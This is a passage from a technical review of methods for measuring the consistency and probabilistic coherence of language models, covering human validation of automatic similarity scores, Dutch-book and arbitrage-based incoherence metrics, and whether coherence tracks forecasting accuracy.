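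They compared these ratings with four automatic scores. Two of them, BLEU and ROUGE, count shared words and phrases. The other two, BERTScore and the Universal Sentence Encoder, or USE, compare embeddings. Over all pairs, the rank correlations with people's ratings lay close together, between 0.71 and 0.75. They varied much more between models and types of prompt:

| Model and prompts | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | USE |
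|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, story questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama, real prompts | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral, story questions | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral, real prompts | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

USE was the best of the four scores for Llama and the worst for Mistral. If a study using USE finds Llama more consistent than Mistral, some of the difference could come from how well USE works on each model's answers. The scores also did worse on real prompts than on story questions for all three models, with one small exception, BLEU for Mistral. A score validated on a standard dataset may therefore be less reliable on the prompts people give chatbots.

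When Wu and colleagues averaged the pairs to score each response against the other nine, the correlation for USE rose to 0.81. A combination of 16 statistics based on the probabilities of individual words reached 0.82 without comparing responses. Wu and colleagues still consider the automatic methods imperfect and recommend more human evaluation. The models were small and their responses short, so the correlations may differ for current systems.

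The ratings are also a limited standard for consistency checks because people rated similarity rather than contradiction. Two good replies to a request for dinner ideas may have nothing in common without contradicting each other, but a model that gives both is inconsistent under the definition used by Wu and colleagues.

### What a study needs to disclose

The missing information is often basic. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, make the same complaint about the wider field of robustness, where the lack of standard definitions makes studies hard to compare. A reader who wants to compare two consistency scores needs the following details from both studies:

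- **The definition.** This includes the formula, and whether repeated wrong answers count as consistent, inconsistent or not at all.
- **The questions.** The reader needs to know where they came from, how many there were, who or what wrote the variants, and how many variants failed a check for meaning. The number of variants per question is essential, because *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) finds that fewer questions keep a single answer as the number of paraphrases grows.
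- **The elicitation.** Researchers should give the exact model version, the full prompt, the temperature and the number of runs, and say whether they scored every answer or only the median. For a rewording test, they should also report how often answers change when the wording stays the same.
- **The grading.** This means the matching rule or judge, with its version, instructions and cut-off, and its agreement with people on a sample of the same answers. It also covers answers that the grader could not read. Hupkes and Bogoychev, for example, explain that they left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their consistency results because they could not parse its English answers automatically, which gave it an accuracy of 4.8% on the English questions.
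- **The aggregation.** Researchers should state the weight of each question and check, and list any prompts or questions they excluded after seeing the results.

Publishing the raw answers is even more useful, because other researchers can then regrade them and apply a different formula. To change the questions or the temperature, they would have to run the models again, which they can't do once a company has withdrawn a model.

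## Measures that put different checks in one unit

A trader can profit by betting against contradictory probabilities, whichever rule they break. Profit could therefore serve as the common unit that the early scores lacked. The idea rests on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of stated probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book (a combination of bets that makes a profit whatever the outcome) exists against it.

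Andrews sets out the theorem for language models by treating each stated probability p as the price, in dollars, of a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. A trader can buy or sell any number of tickets at that price, including fractions. A trader who buys b tickets gains b(1 − p) dollars if the event happens and loses bp dollars if it doesn't. A negative b means selling. A Dutch book is a choice of b for each event that leaves the trader with a profit in every possible outcome.

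If some probability distribution fits all the prices, every bet has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that averages zero can't make a profit in every outcome, which proves the easier half of the theorem. The harder half is that if no distribution fits the prices, some combination of bets makes a profit in every outcome.

In an example from Filbry and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked two questions in separate chats. It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of it. Suppose a ticket on each forecast pays $1 if it comes true. A trader buys the first ticket for 60 cents and sells the second for 80, keeping the 20-cent difference. If Russia controls 75% or more, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If it controls less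 than 70%, neither pays. If it ends up in between, only the first ticket pays, and the trader collects another dollar. When two wordings of the same question get different probabilities, the trader buys the cheaper ticket and sells the more expensive one.

But a trader who can make 20 cents this way can make $20 with a hundred tickets of each kind, and so on without limit. Filbry and colleagues therefore treat Dutch books as a yes-or-no test. Paleka and colleagues find such a test too strict, because forecasts are never perfectly consistent in practice. They say an election model shouldn't be discarded just because it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

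A graded measure needs a limit on the betting. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, point out that the number of tickets depends on how much the gambler wants to bet, not on how incoherent the bookmaker's prices are, so they divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets. Researchers have since tested language models with one limit of this kind and one that works quite differently.

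### A cap on the number of tickets

The first limit lets the trader buy and sell at most one ticket in total, which they can split among the events. The score is the largest profit that the trader can then guarantee:

max over b, with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of [min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)].

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. Andrews proposed this score for language models, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* applies it to forecasts of stock returns. The best bets can be found by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

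Suppose a model gives an event a 50% probability and its opposite 60%. The trader sells the model half of a $1 ticket on each, takes in 55 cents and pays out 50 cents whatever happens. The guaranteed profit is $0.05 per ticket.

This figure is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecast. Moving each answer by 0.05, to 45% and 55%, makes them coherent. The guaranteed profit per ticket and this distance are always equal. If every answer lies within 0.05 of some coherent forecast, the trader's average profit under that forecast is at most 0.05 per ticket, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed the average. *Dutch Books for Language Models* proves that the trader can always reach this limit. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short version of the same proof and credits the result to earlier work. So even without the betting, a score of 0.05 means that at least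 one answer must change by at least five percentage points to make the forecast coherent.

The score covers all the queried events at once. In the basic version of the stock test, the next day's return falls into one of four ranges. The researchers ask about all 14 events that consist of some but not all of these ranges, each in a separate session. In one case, the model gave these probabilities, with returns measured in recent standard deviations:

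- between −1 and 0: 40.00%
- between 0 and 1: 38.33%
- between −1 and 1: 81.67%

The probabilities for the two narrow ranges should add up to the probability for the wide one, but they fall short by 3.34 points. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes 1.1 cents in every outcome. Any two of these probabilities are compatible, so a test that compared them in pairs would miss the error. The linear program searches all combinations of bets, so the researchers didn't have to write an addition rule for these three events.

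Such a search gets harder as the set of events grows. Four ranges give four possible outcomes for one day but 256 for four days. Checking a large set for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Dragonevskiy therefore considers traders who may combine only a few claims at a time. A trader limited to two claims can exploit a faulty negation, and one limited to three can exploit the stock example. Raising the limit can reveal more incoherence but never less. Paleka and colleagues also use small sets of two to four questions, but they test each set against one named rule.

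### Prices that move against the trader

Paleka and colleagues let the prices move instead of capping the number of tickets. They imagine a market maker, a dealer who always offers to trade, whose opening prices are the model's probabilities. The price of a ticket on an event rises when the trader buys and falls when the trader sells. Each further ticket is less profitable than the last, and the guaranteed profit stops growing once the prices are coherent.

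They use a logarithmic market maker. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ receives

ln(p₁/p₀) if the event happens, and ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] if it doesn't.

A negative amount is a loss. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee, in dollars, by choosing new prices.

If a forecast gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning, and no third party can win, the trader moves both prices to 50%. The trader then loses ln(0.6/0.5), or 18.2 cents, on the winning party and gains ln(0.5/0.4), or 22.3 cents, on the losing party. The profit is 4.1 cents whoever wins, and no other choice of prices guarantees more.

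The general formula for a negation check takes only a few steps. Let a be the model's probability for an event and b its probability for the opposite. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p. The total profit from both markets is

2 ln p − ln[a(1 − b)] if the event happens, and

2 ln(1 − p) − ln[(1 − a)b] if it doesn't.

Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where they are equal. This happens when

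p/(1 − p) = √[a(1 − b)] / √[(1 − a)b].

Putting this p back into either line gives the violation score:

V = −2 ln(√[a(1 − b)] + √[(1 − a)b]).

If b equals 1 − a, the sum in the brackets is a + (1 − a) = 1, so the score is 0. For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the best new prices are about 0.449 and 0.551, and the score is 0.010.

The same definition covers the other rules. One of them says that P(A) × P(B if A) must equal P(A and B). Here the market maker cancels the trade on "B if A" whenever A doesn't happen. If x is the product and y is the stated probability of both events, the score works out to

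V = −2 ln(√(xy) + √[(1 − x)(1 − y)]).

Suppose a model gives A a 50% probability, and B a 70% probability if A happens. Together these imply a 35% probability that both happen, but the model gives 45%. This inconsistency also scores 0.010, and the trader again makes about one cent, although the model has broken a different rule, on three questions instead of two. For most of the ten rules the algebra is unwieldy, so the researchers' program adjusts the prices step by step, keeping the trader's profit equal in all outcomes, until the prices are consistent.

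In this unit, scores from different checks add up to the trader's total profit. *Dutch Books for Language Models* stresses that nobody can trade at a model's stated probabilities, so the profits it reports measure incoherence, not financial returns.

Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation on every check. They chose this threshold to match a forecast that gives the Democrats and the Republicans probabilities adding up to 110%. The tolerance in percentage points depends on the probabilities. When a model gives an event and its opposite probabilities near 50%, their total can differ from 100% by almost ten points and still pass. If it gives the event 1% and its opposite 96%, the total is only three points short of 100%, but the model scores 0.0103 and fails.

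The score rises sharply when a model is confident in contradictory answers. A model that gives 99% to both an event and its opposite scores 3.23, more than 300 times as much as one that answers 50% and 60%. If it gives 100% to both, the score is infinite. One such pair of answers would make the average infinite too. The tester can prevent this by capping probabilities just short of 0 and 1, but the average would then depend on the cap.

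### Violations measured against random noise

Paleka and colleagues propose a second measure, the frequentist metric, which compares a contradiction with the errors an honest but imprecise forecaster would make and does not involve betting.

This imaginary forecaster has a perfect simulator of the world. To answer a question, the forecaster runs the simulator n times and reports the share of runs in which the event happened. If the true probability is T, the reported share has mean T and variance T(1 − T)/n. The forecaster makes fresh runs for every question, so the errors are independent.

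For an event and its opposite, the two answers then add up to 1 on average. The variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. The tester doesn't know the true probabilities and puts the stated ones, a and b, in their place. Dividing the gap by its standard deviation and leaving out n gives

v = |a + b − 1| / √[a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)].

Paleka and colleagues also add 0.001 in the denominator to prevent division by zero when a model is certain of both answers. This hardly changes the scores below.

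Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.14. Multiplying the score by √n converts it to standard deviations. Paleka and colleagues set n to 400, so the gap is 2.9 standard deviations. They count anything above 2.58 standard deviations, or a score of 0.129, as a violation. The imaginary forecaster would exceed that level by chance about 1% of the time.

The other rules are handled the same way. Where a rule multiplies probabilities, the researchers drop the products of errors, which are much smaller than the rest of the error. The example with 50%, 70% and 45% scores 0.15, so it is rated about the same as the negation pair on the frequentist metric too.

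Paleka and colleagues chose 400 runs to make the frequentist metric about as strict as the arbitrage metric on simple examples, not to estimate how noisy any real model is. The match is close but not exact. Answers of 50% and 59.5% count as a violation on the frequentist metric, with a score of 0.136, but pass on the arbitrage metric, with 0.009. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true of a real model.

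### Where the three measures disagree

Paleka and colleagues objected to the 2023 negation score because it treats the answers (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) as equally bad. The newer measures give these scores (own calculation for most of the second column):

| Measure | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.89, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from 1, as in 2023 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Guaranteed profit per ticket | 0.05 | 0.05 |
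| Arbitrage metric | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Frequentist metric | 0.14 | 0.30 |

The second pair is five to six times as bad on the arbitrage metric and about twice as bad on the frequentist metric. The pairs tie on profit per ticket. For a negation check, profit per ticket is half of the 2023 score, so the objection applies to it too. But it does provide a common unit, and it covers every relation among the queried events. A common unit and greater strictness about probabilities near 0 and 1 are therefore separate properties, and a tester who wants both has to check for each.

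The arbitrage and frequentist metrics agree on which pair is worse, but they can still disagree about which model is worse on average. For small violations of the negation rule, the arbitrage score is roughly half the square of the frequentist score, so doubling a violation about quadruples the trader's profit. Suppose one model answers two negation checks with 0.5 and 0.6 both times. Another answers the first with 0.5 and 0.5 and the second with 0.5 and 0.68. Their average scores are (own calculation):

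| Measure | Two moderate violations | One larger violation |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed profit per ticket | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| Arbitrage metric | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Frequentist metric | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The first model is more consistent by the arbitrage metric and less consistent by the other two. Squaring the gaps in the 2023 score had the same effect. A common unit lets testers combine different checks, but they still have to decide how much worse one large contradiction is than several small ones.

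### What the tester still has to choose

The arbitrage metric is stricter near 0 and 1 because its market maker uses logarithms. Paleka and colleagues define the metric for any proper scoring rule, so the squared penalty behind the Brier score could be used instead. With a squared rule, the trader earns the amount by which the new prices reduce the penalty. For a negation check, the guaranteed profit is then (a + b − 1)²/2 (own calculation), so the two pairs tie again. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that de Finetti's betting argument and his argument from the squared penalty lead to the same concept of coherence, and give conditions under which other strictly proper rules do too. These rules can therefore classify the same forecasts as incoherent but score their severity differently.

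A measure with capped bets depends on the cap in a similar way. *Measures of incoherence* considers three ways to size a bet: by the number of tickets, by the most the bookmaker could lose on it, and by the most the gambler could lose on it. The cap can apply to the sum of all bets or to the largest bet, which makes six measures. For an event and its opposite, both priced at 0.6, the paper gives a score of 0.1 if the total is capped at one ticket, and 0.2 if each bet is capped at one ticket.

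For the two pairs from the table above, with the model as the bookmaker and the trader as the gambler, the six measures give (own calculation):

| What is capped at 1 | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.89, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets, in total | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Tickets, per event | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| The model's possible loss, in total | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| The model's possible loss, per event | 0.167 | 0.101 |
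| The trader's possible loss, in total | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| The trader's possible loss, per event | 0.200 | 0.112 |

Four of the measures give the two pairs the same score, and the other two score the first pair as worse, so none supports the intuition that the second pair is the more serious contradiction. That intuition may still be right, especially for someone who relies on very small probabilities, but it doesn't follow from the idea of a Dutch book.

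The choice between a total cap and a cap per event also determines how separate contradictions add up. *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2014) connects each cap to a different distance from the nearest coherent forecast, based on the smallest changes that would make the whole set of answers coherent. With a total cap of one ticket, the guaranteed profit equals the largest change to any single answer. With a cap of one ticket per event, it equals the sum of all the changes. In the stock example, these profits are 0.011 and 0.033.

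Suppose a model answers 0.5 and 0.6 on each of two unrelated negation checks, and the tester scores all four answers together. The total cap gives 0.05, the same as for one check, because the trader gains nothing by splitting the ticket between them. The cap per event gives 0.20, twice the score for one check. With a hundred such checks, the total cap would still give 0.05, while the cap per event would give 10. The total cap is suitable for finding the worst fault in a set of answers, but it doesn't show how many faults there are. *Dutch Books for Language Models* handles this partly by scoring each stock and date separately and averaging the scores. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, a philosophical comparison of such measures, argues that one particular Dutch book measure and its matching distance are especially suitable for judging a whole set of beliefs.

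Violation rates also depend on the threshold. Paleka and colleagues set the cut-off for the frequentist metric by imagining a forecaster with 400 simulator runs, though the theory gives no reason to prefer that number. With 100 runs, the cut-off would have doubled to 0.258. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 would then pass, while 0.89 and 0.01 would still fail.

The number of questions in a tuple matters too. Paleka and colleagues compare two wordings at a time, but they also give a formula for n wordings of the same question:

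V = −n ln[(p₁p₂…pₙ)^(1/n) + ((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ))^(1/n)].

If half of the answers are 0.5 and half are 0.6, the terms in the brackets stay the same as wordings are added, so the score grows in proportion to n. It is 0.010 for two wordings, 0.020 for four and 0.051 for ten. The trader earns more because there are more markets to trade in, but the model's answers are no more inconsistent than before, and the guaranteed profit per ticket stays at 0.05.

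Dividing the arbitrage score by the number of wordings would solve the problem in this example but not in general. If a model's answers scatter randomly around 50% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, doubling the number of wordings from two to four triples the average score, from about 0.02 to about 0.06 (own calculation).

The profit per ticket also depends on the questions. Adding an event can raise the score but never lower it, because the trader can ignore the new ticket. A model tested on 14 events has more chances to contradict itself than one tested on four. *Dutch Books for Language Models* acknowledges that the score describes a forecast for a particular set of events.

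### Answers without probabilities

All three measures need a probability for every statement and a known logical relation between the statements. A chatbot's written answers usually provide neither. For short claims, a tester can get a probability indirectly. Dragonevskiy uses the probability that a model answers yes when asked whether a claim is true, and treats two phrasings of one claim as the same bet offered at two prices. With this method, testers can score some yes-or-no and paraphrase checks in the common unit.

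Longer answers are harder to score by the trader's profit. If a model gives different advice in reply to two versions of a question, a tester would first have to split each reply into separate claims, decide which claims conflict and obtain a probability for each. A mistake in any step would change the profit. Scores for written answers, such as agreement between pairs or entropy over groups of meanings, therefore still have their own units, and converting them into cents would require these steps as well as a new formula.

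## What the common measures found, and whether consistency tracks accuracy

If consistent forecasters also tend to be accurate, testers could rank forecasters on questions about 2040 without waiting for the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues tested for this link with the arbitrage and frequentist metrics, on 2024 models that developers have since replaced.

The forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold supplied 242 questions that resolved between May and mid-August 2024. For the second set, a language model wrote questions from news articles of July and August 2024. News mostly reports things that happened, so the answer would usually be "yes". To vary the answers, the researchers had a model alter the questions, for example by turning one about Tesla updating its cars' software in China into one about Ford in the United States. An AI search service supplied the outcomes, with an error rate below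 5%, and the researchers used 1,000 of these questions to measure accuracy.

The 15 forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Most models counted as two forecasters, one that answered with only a number and one that wrote out its reasoning first. For each of the ten checks, every forecaster answered 200 tuples built from site questions and 300 built from news questions, except o1-preview, which answered only 50 per check because of its cost.

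The common unit makes the rules comparable. On site questions, a trader could guarantee an average of 11 cents per tuple against o1-mini on the "or" check, 7 cents on negation and 2 cents on the "and" check. Part of the gap between negation and "and" arises because the "and" rule accepts a range of answers, while negation accepts only one. The "or" rule also accepts a range, so this difference doesn't explain why its average was the highest. o1-mini exceeded the one-cent threshold on 58% of negations.

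### Correlations with the Brier score

In the next table, a positive number means that forecasters with larger violations also had worse Brier scores.

| Check | What must hold | Site questions, arbitrage | Site questions, frequentist | News questions, arbitrage | News questions, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | Both wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
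| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| And | P(A and B) lies in the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Or | P(A or B) lies in the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
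| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Double conditional | The same for three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Paleka and colleagues remark that combining checks seems to improve the correlation. The ten separate correlations average 0.48 and 0.60 on site questions and 0.23 and 0.31 on news questions (own calculation), and the combined score is higher than the average in all four columns. But the conditional check alone is higher still in every column. Combining checks is therefore sensible when a tester doesn't know which one to trust, though a tester who does know would get a slightly higher correlation from that check alone.

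These correlations come from very few forecasters, 14 for site questions and 12 for news questions in the published plots. With 14 independent forecasters, the 95% interval would be 0.13 to 0.87 for the correlation of 0.62, and 0.76 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.92. With 12, it would be −0.77 to 0.27 for the correlation of −0.36, so the negative result for negation could be due to chance (own calculation). The real uncertainty is larger, because several forecasters are the same model with a different prompt. The 0.92 is also the highest of 40 noisy correlations, so it is probably partly due to chance.

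The researchers left out forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, so the results apply to forecasters with at least some skill. One of those excluded was the smallest Llama model when it answered without reasoning. The researchers explain that including such forecasters would have unfairly favoured their hypothesis. That is true of forecasters that are both inconsistent and inaccurate, but the rule would also exclude a forecaster that is consistent but inaccurate, which would have counted against the hypothesis.

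General ability may account for part of the correlation, since better models could be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. The correlations were 0.55 on site questions and 0.38 on news questions. Both are lower than those for the combined consistency scores, though not by much for the arbitrage metric. How much consistency adds to exam results depends on how closely the two are related. If violations and exam errors correlated at 0.7, the 0.62 correlation would shrink to 0.39 among models with equal exam results (own calculation).

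A stronger model can have a worse Brier score than a weaker one if the stronger model's training data end earlier. Paleka et al. (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, also warn that many forms of temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model, make accuracy results hard to trust. Leaked outcomes would make a model look more accurate and probably more consistent, which would raise the correlation between accuracy and consistency.

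### Making a forecaster more consistent

A correlation doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried making a model more consistent, using a system called ArbitrageForecaster. To answer a question, the system writes a related one, such as its negation, asks the model both, and returns the trader's best price for the original question as the corrected forecast.

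Corrected forecasts aren't automatically consistent. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system uses the second answer to correct the first to about 55%. If asked the second question, it uses the third answer and returns about 65%. The two corrected forecasts still differ by ten points. Repeating the correction on these forecasts can bring them closer together.

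Such rounds quickly become expensive. One round with all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies the number by 49. Even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini, the researchers estimated a cost of 2 cents per question for one round and about $2,500 for four. They therefore tried only negation, paraphrase, the two together, and expected evidence, which they applied up to four times in a row with new related questions. The table gives the average arbitrage scores on news questions after four corrections:

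| Corrected for | Negation | Paraphrase | Conditional | All ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction improved consistency on the checks it targeted, but Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable improvement on other checks or in accuracy. Correcting for negation cut violations of the negation rule by almost 90%, but it more than doubled the conditional score and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting for expected evidence made the forecasts more accurate, and the average score fell on all ten checks.

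The combined score did follow accuracy here. Its correlation with the Brier score is 0.84 across the 17 versions of GPT-4o-mini that the paper reports, counting each number of corrections as a separate version. For the negation score the correlation is −0.87, so the versions that best obeyed the negation rule were mostly the least accurate (own calculation). Versions with the same correction resemble one another, so the sample is closer to five independent data points than to 17.

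Removing a contradiction can make a forecast worse. The trader's profit guarantees that the corrected forecasts have a lower total logarithmic penalty over the tuple, but the system returns only the one for the user's question. If a model overlooks the word "not", it may give 10% to both an event and its opposite, and the correction moves both to 50%. If the event then doesn't happen, the correction has spread the error from the negated question to the one the user asked. The total squared penalty falls from 0.82 to 0.50, but the penalty on the user's question rises from 0.01 to 0.25.

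### Stock returns

*Dutch Books for Language Models* covers newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and uses the guaranteed profit per ticket as its measure. The data cover 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025. In the standard test of 14 events, a model sees a stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about 100 times as high. Mistral's figure means that, on average, at least one of its 14 answers had to move by 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Ranking the 15 models by profit and by Brier score gave largely the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Profit separated the models more clearly. The 95% interval for the difference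 between two models excluded zero in 101 of the 105 pairs for profit, but in only 32 for the Brier score.

The Brier scores are so close together because next-day returns are very hard to predict. If returns follow a normal distribution, a forecaster who ignores the stock's history and states the normal frequency of each event would expect a score of about 0.205 (own calculation), near the middle of the models' range. In general, if t is the true probability and p the stated one,

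expected Brier score = average of t(1 − t) + average of (p − t)².

The first term is the same for every model and makes up nearly all of the score here. Profit has no such floor and can fall to zero, so comparing its hundredfold range with the score's range of 0.02 exaggerates the contrast.

The formula also helps explain the high correlation. When no model can predict much about tomorrow's return, the models' answers differ mainly in how far they depart from the usual frequencies, and incoherent answers necessarily depart from them. The link could well be weaker for elections or wars, where forecasters also differ in their knowledge. The outcomes may also have been in some models' training data, as the paper acknowledges, which would make those models both more accurate and more coherent.

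For GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers also changed the way they asked:

- **Irrelevant remarks.** They added one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast. Most notes raised incoherence significantly, including one about having had coffee that morning. The largest increases came from a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and from a remark about feeling optimistic. At worst, such details raised incoherence by an order of magnitude.
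- **Several questions at once.** Incoherence fell when the model saw an event together with its opposite, and rose when it saw pairs with a looser logical connection. When it saw all 14 events in one query, incoherence almost disappeared, and what was left was about as large as rounding would produce.
- **Linked events.** With two stocks, adding 16 events that involved both raised the average profit by 0.0024. This could have happened just because there were more questions. The researchers therefore compared sets of eight events, some of which contained all four ways in which one event could occur, so that their probabilities had to add up. Profit was higher for these sets, by 0.0010 with two stocks and 0.0021 with two days.
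- **Useful information.** Summary statistics of the past returns made the forecasts more coherent. A recent headline about the company made them much less coherent, and so did instructions for a forecasting procedure.

Chance explains little of the incoherence in the standard test, since 95% of this model's answers were identical in all five runs. The researchers also asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead and found average profits of 0.007 to 0.008, roughly four times the next-day figure. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for those forecasts until the actual returns are known.

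The paper cautions that the models might rank differently under other conditions. If every model became almost perfectly coherent when shown the 14 events together, as GPT-OSS-120B did, there would be hardly any differences in coherence from which to predict accuracy.

### A test that found almost no correlation

Raj and colleagues concluded in 2022 that consistency and accuracy don't correlate on the misconception questions of TruthfulQA. For OPT-2.7B's answers, the correlations between the consistency measures and two accuracy measures ranged from −0.25 to 0.11. In 2023, Raj and colleagues repeated the analysis with text-davinci-003 and reached the same conclusion, though one result fits it poorly. The entropy measure's correlation with BLEURT, an accuracy score that rates how close an answer is to reference answers, was 0.44 in magnitude. That is slightly more than the 0.41 between BLEURT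 and the other accuracy score, which counts shared words.

These correlations compare questions within one model, and show whether it is more often right where its answers agree. In their work on forecasters, Paleka and colleagues compare models to see whether the more consistent ones are more accurate overall. A tester could find either relation without the other.

The TruthfulQA papers also report averages for each model, so models can be compared. For the eight models of 2023, consistency by the paraphrase classifier has a correlation of −0.47 with word-overlap accuracy and −0.77 with BLEURT (own calculation), so the more consistent models tended to be less accurate. For the five models of 2022, the correlation with word-overlap accuracy is 0.76, but leaving out GPT-3, which the researchers ran on only 100 of the questions, reverses the correlation to −0.93 (own calculation).

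### Why the results differ

Raj and colleagues found that as the OPT models grew, their accuracy on TruthfulQA tended to fall while their consistency rose. The task explains much of this result, since a larger model may have learned a misconception well enough to repeat it however the question is worded. In 2022, Raj and colleagues called for a test on datasets where larger models do better.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* compares accuracy and consistency for 34 models on six ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. The correlation between the two was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters, but −0.51 among smaller models. The paper suggests the negative correlation may arise because weak models repeat one answer whatever the wording.

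The accuracy figures support this. Six of the small models have almost identical accuracy on every benchmark, with 22% on one and 27% on another, as they would if all six always chose the same option. The choice of models can therefore reverse the result even on an ordinary task. Excluding forecasters with Brier scores above 0.25 makes a reversal less likely.

Noisy measures can also make a correlation look weaker than it is. If the two accuracy scores for TruthfulQA are equally good and their errors are independent, a correlation of 0.41 between them implies that each correlates at only 0.64 with true accuracy. A real correlation of 0.5 between consistency and accuracy would then appear as 0.32 (own calculation). The correlation also depends on the kind of check. In the forecasting study, the paraphrase check, which is the closest to that of Raj and colleagues, had correlations of only 0.13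 and 0.24 on news questions. Much of the difference between the two groups' conclusions comes from comparing paraphrase checks with conditional-probability checks.

Even when accuracy and consistency correlate strongly across models, a change that improves one doesn't necessarily improve the other. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, letting models reason five times and vote on the answer typically raised accuracy by less than 3% but lowered consistency by about 7%. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) report something similar for calibration in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Common methods of reducing calibration error left logical violations unchanged, and models were less confident on the logically easier question 31% of the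 time.

For questions with one right answer, higher accuracy alone raises consistency. To remove this effect when comparing two methods of obtaining answers in different languages, *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) proposes grouping pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right, then testing whether one method is still more consistent within these groups. Nearly all the information must come from pairs where both answers are wrong, since two right answers agree and a right answer disagrees with a wrong one.

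No equally simple argument connects incoherent probabilities to accuracy. There is always a coherent set of forecasts that is better than a given incoherent set, but another model's coherent forecasts can be far worse than the incoherent ones. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) describes the link that Paleka and colleagues found as empirical, and notes that earlier work on Dutch books for language models gives no general bound on calibration error.

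### What this means for weighting checks

Testers who want a substitute for accuracy have a reason to give the two conditional checks more weight than negation or "or", because only the conditional checks had correlations of at least 0.69 in all four columns. But weights fitted to 14 forecasters would partly reflect chance, so testers should choose the weights on one group of forecasters and test them on another.

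The combined score is a plain average, so the checks with the largest violations contribute most to it. For GPT-4o-mini on news questions, the "but" check and the two conditional checks make up two thirds of the combined arbitrage score. For o1-mini on site questions, the "or", "and–or" and "but" checks make up half of it, and none of the three had a correlation with accuracy above 0.20 on those questions (own calculation). This may be one reason the combined arbitrage score predicted accuracy less well there than the combined frequentist score did.

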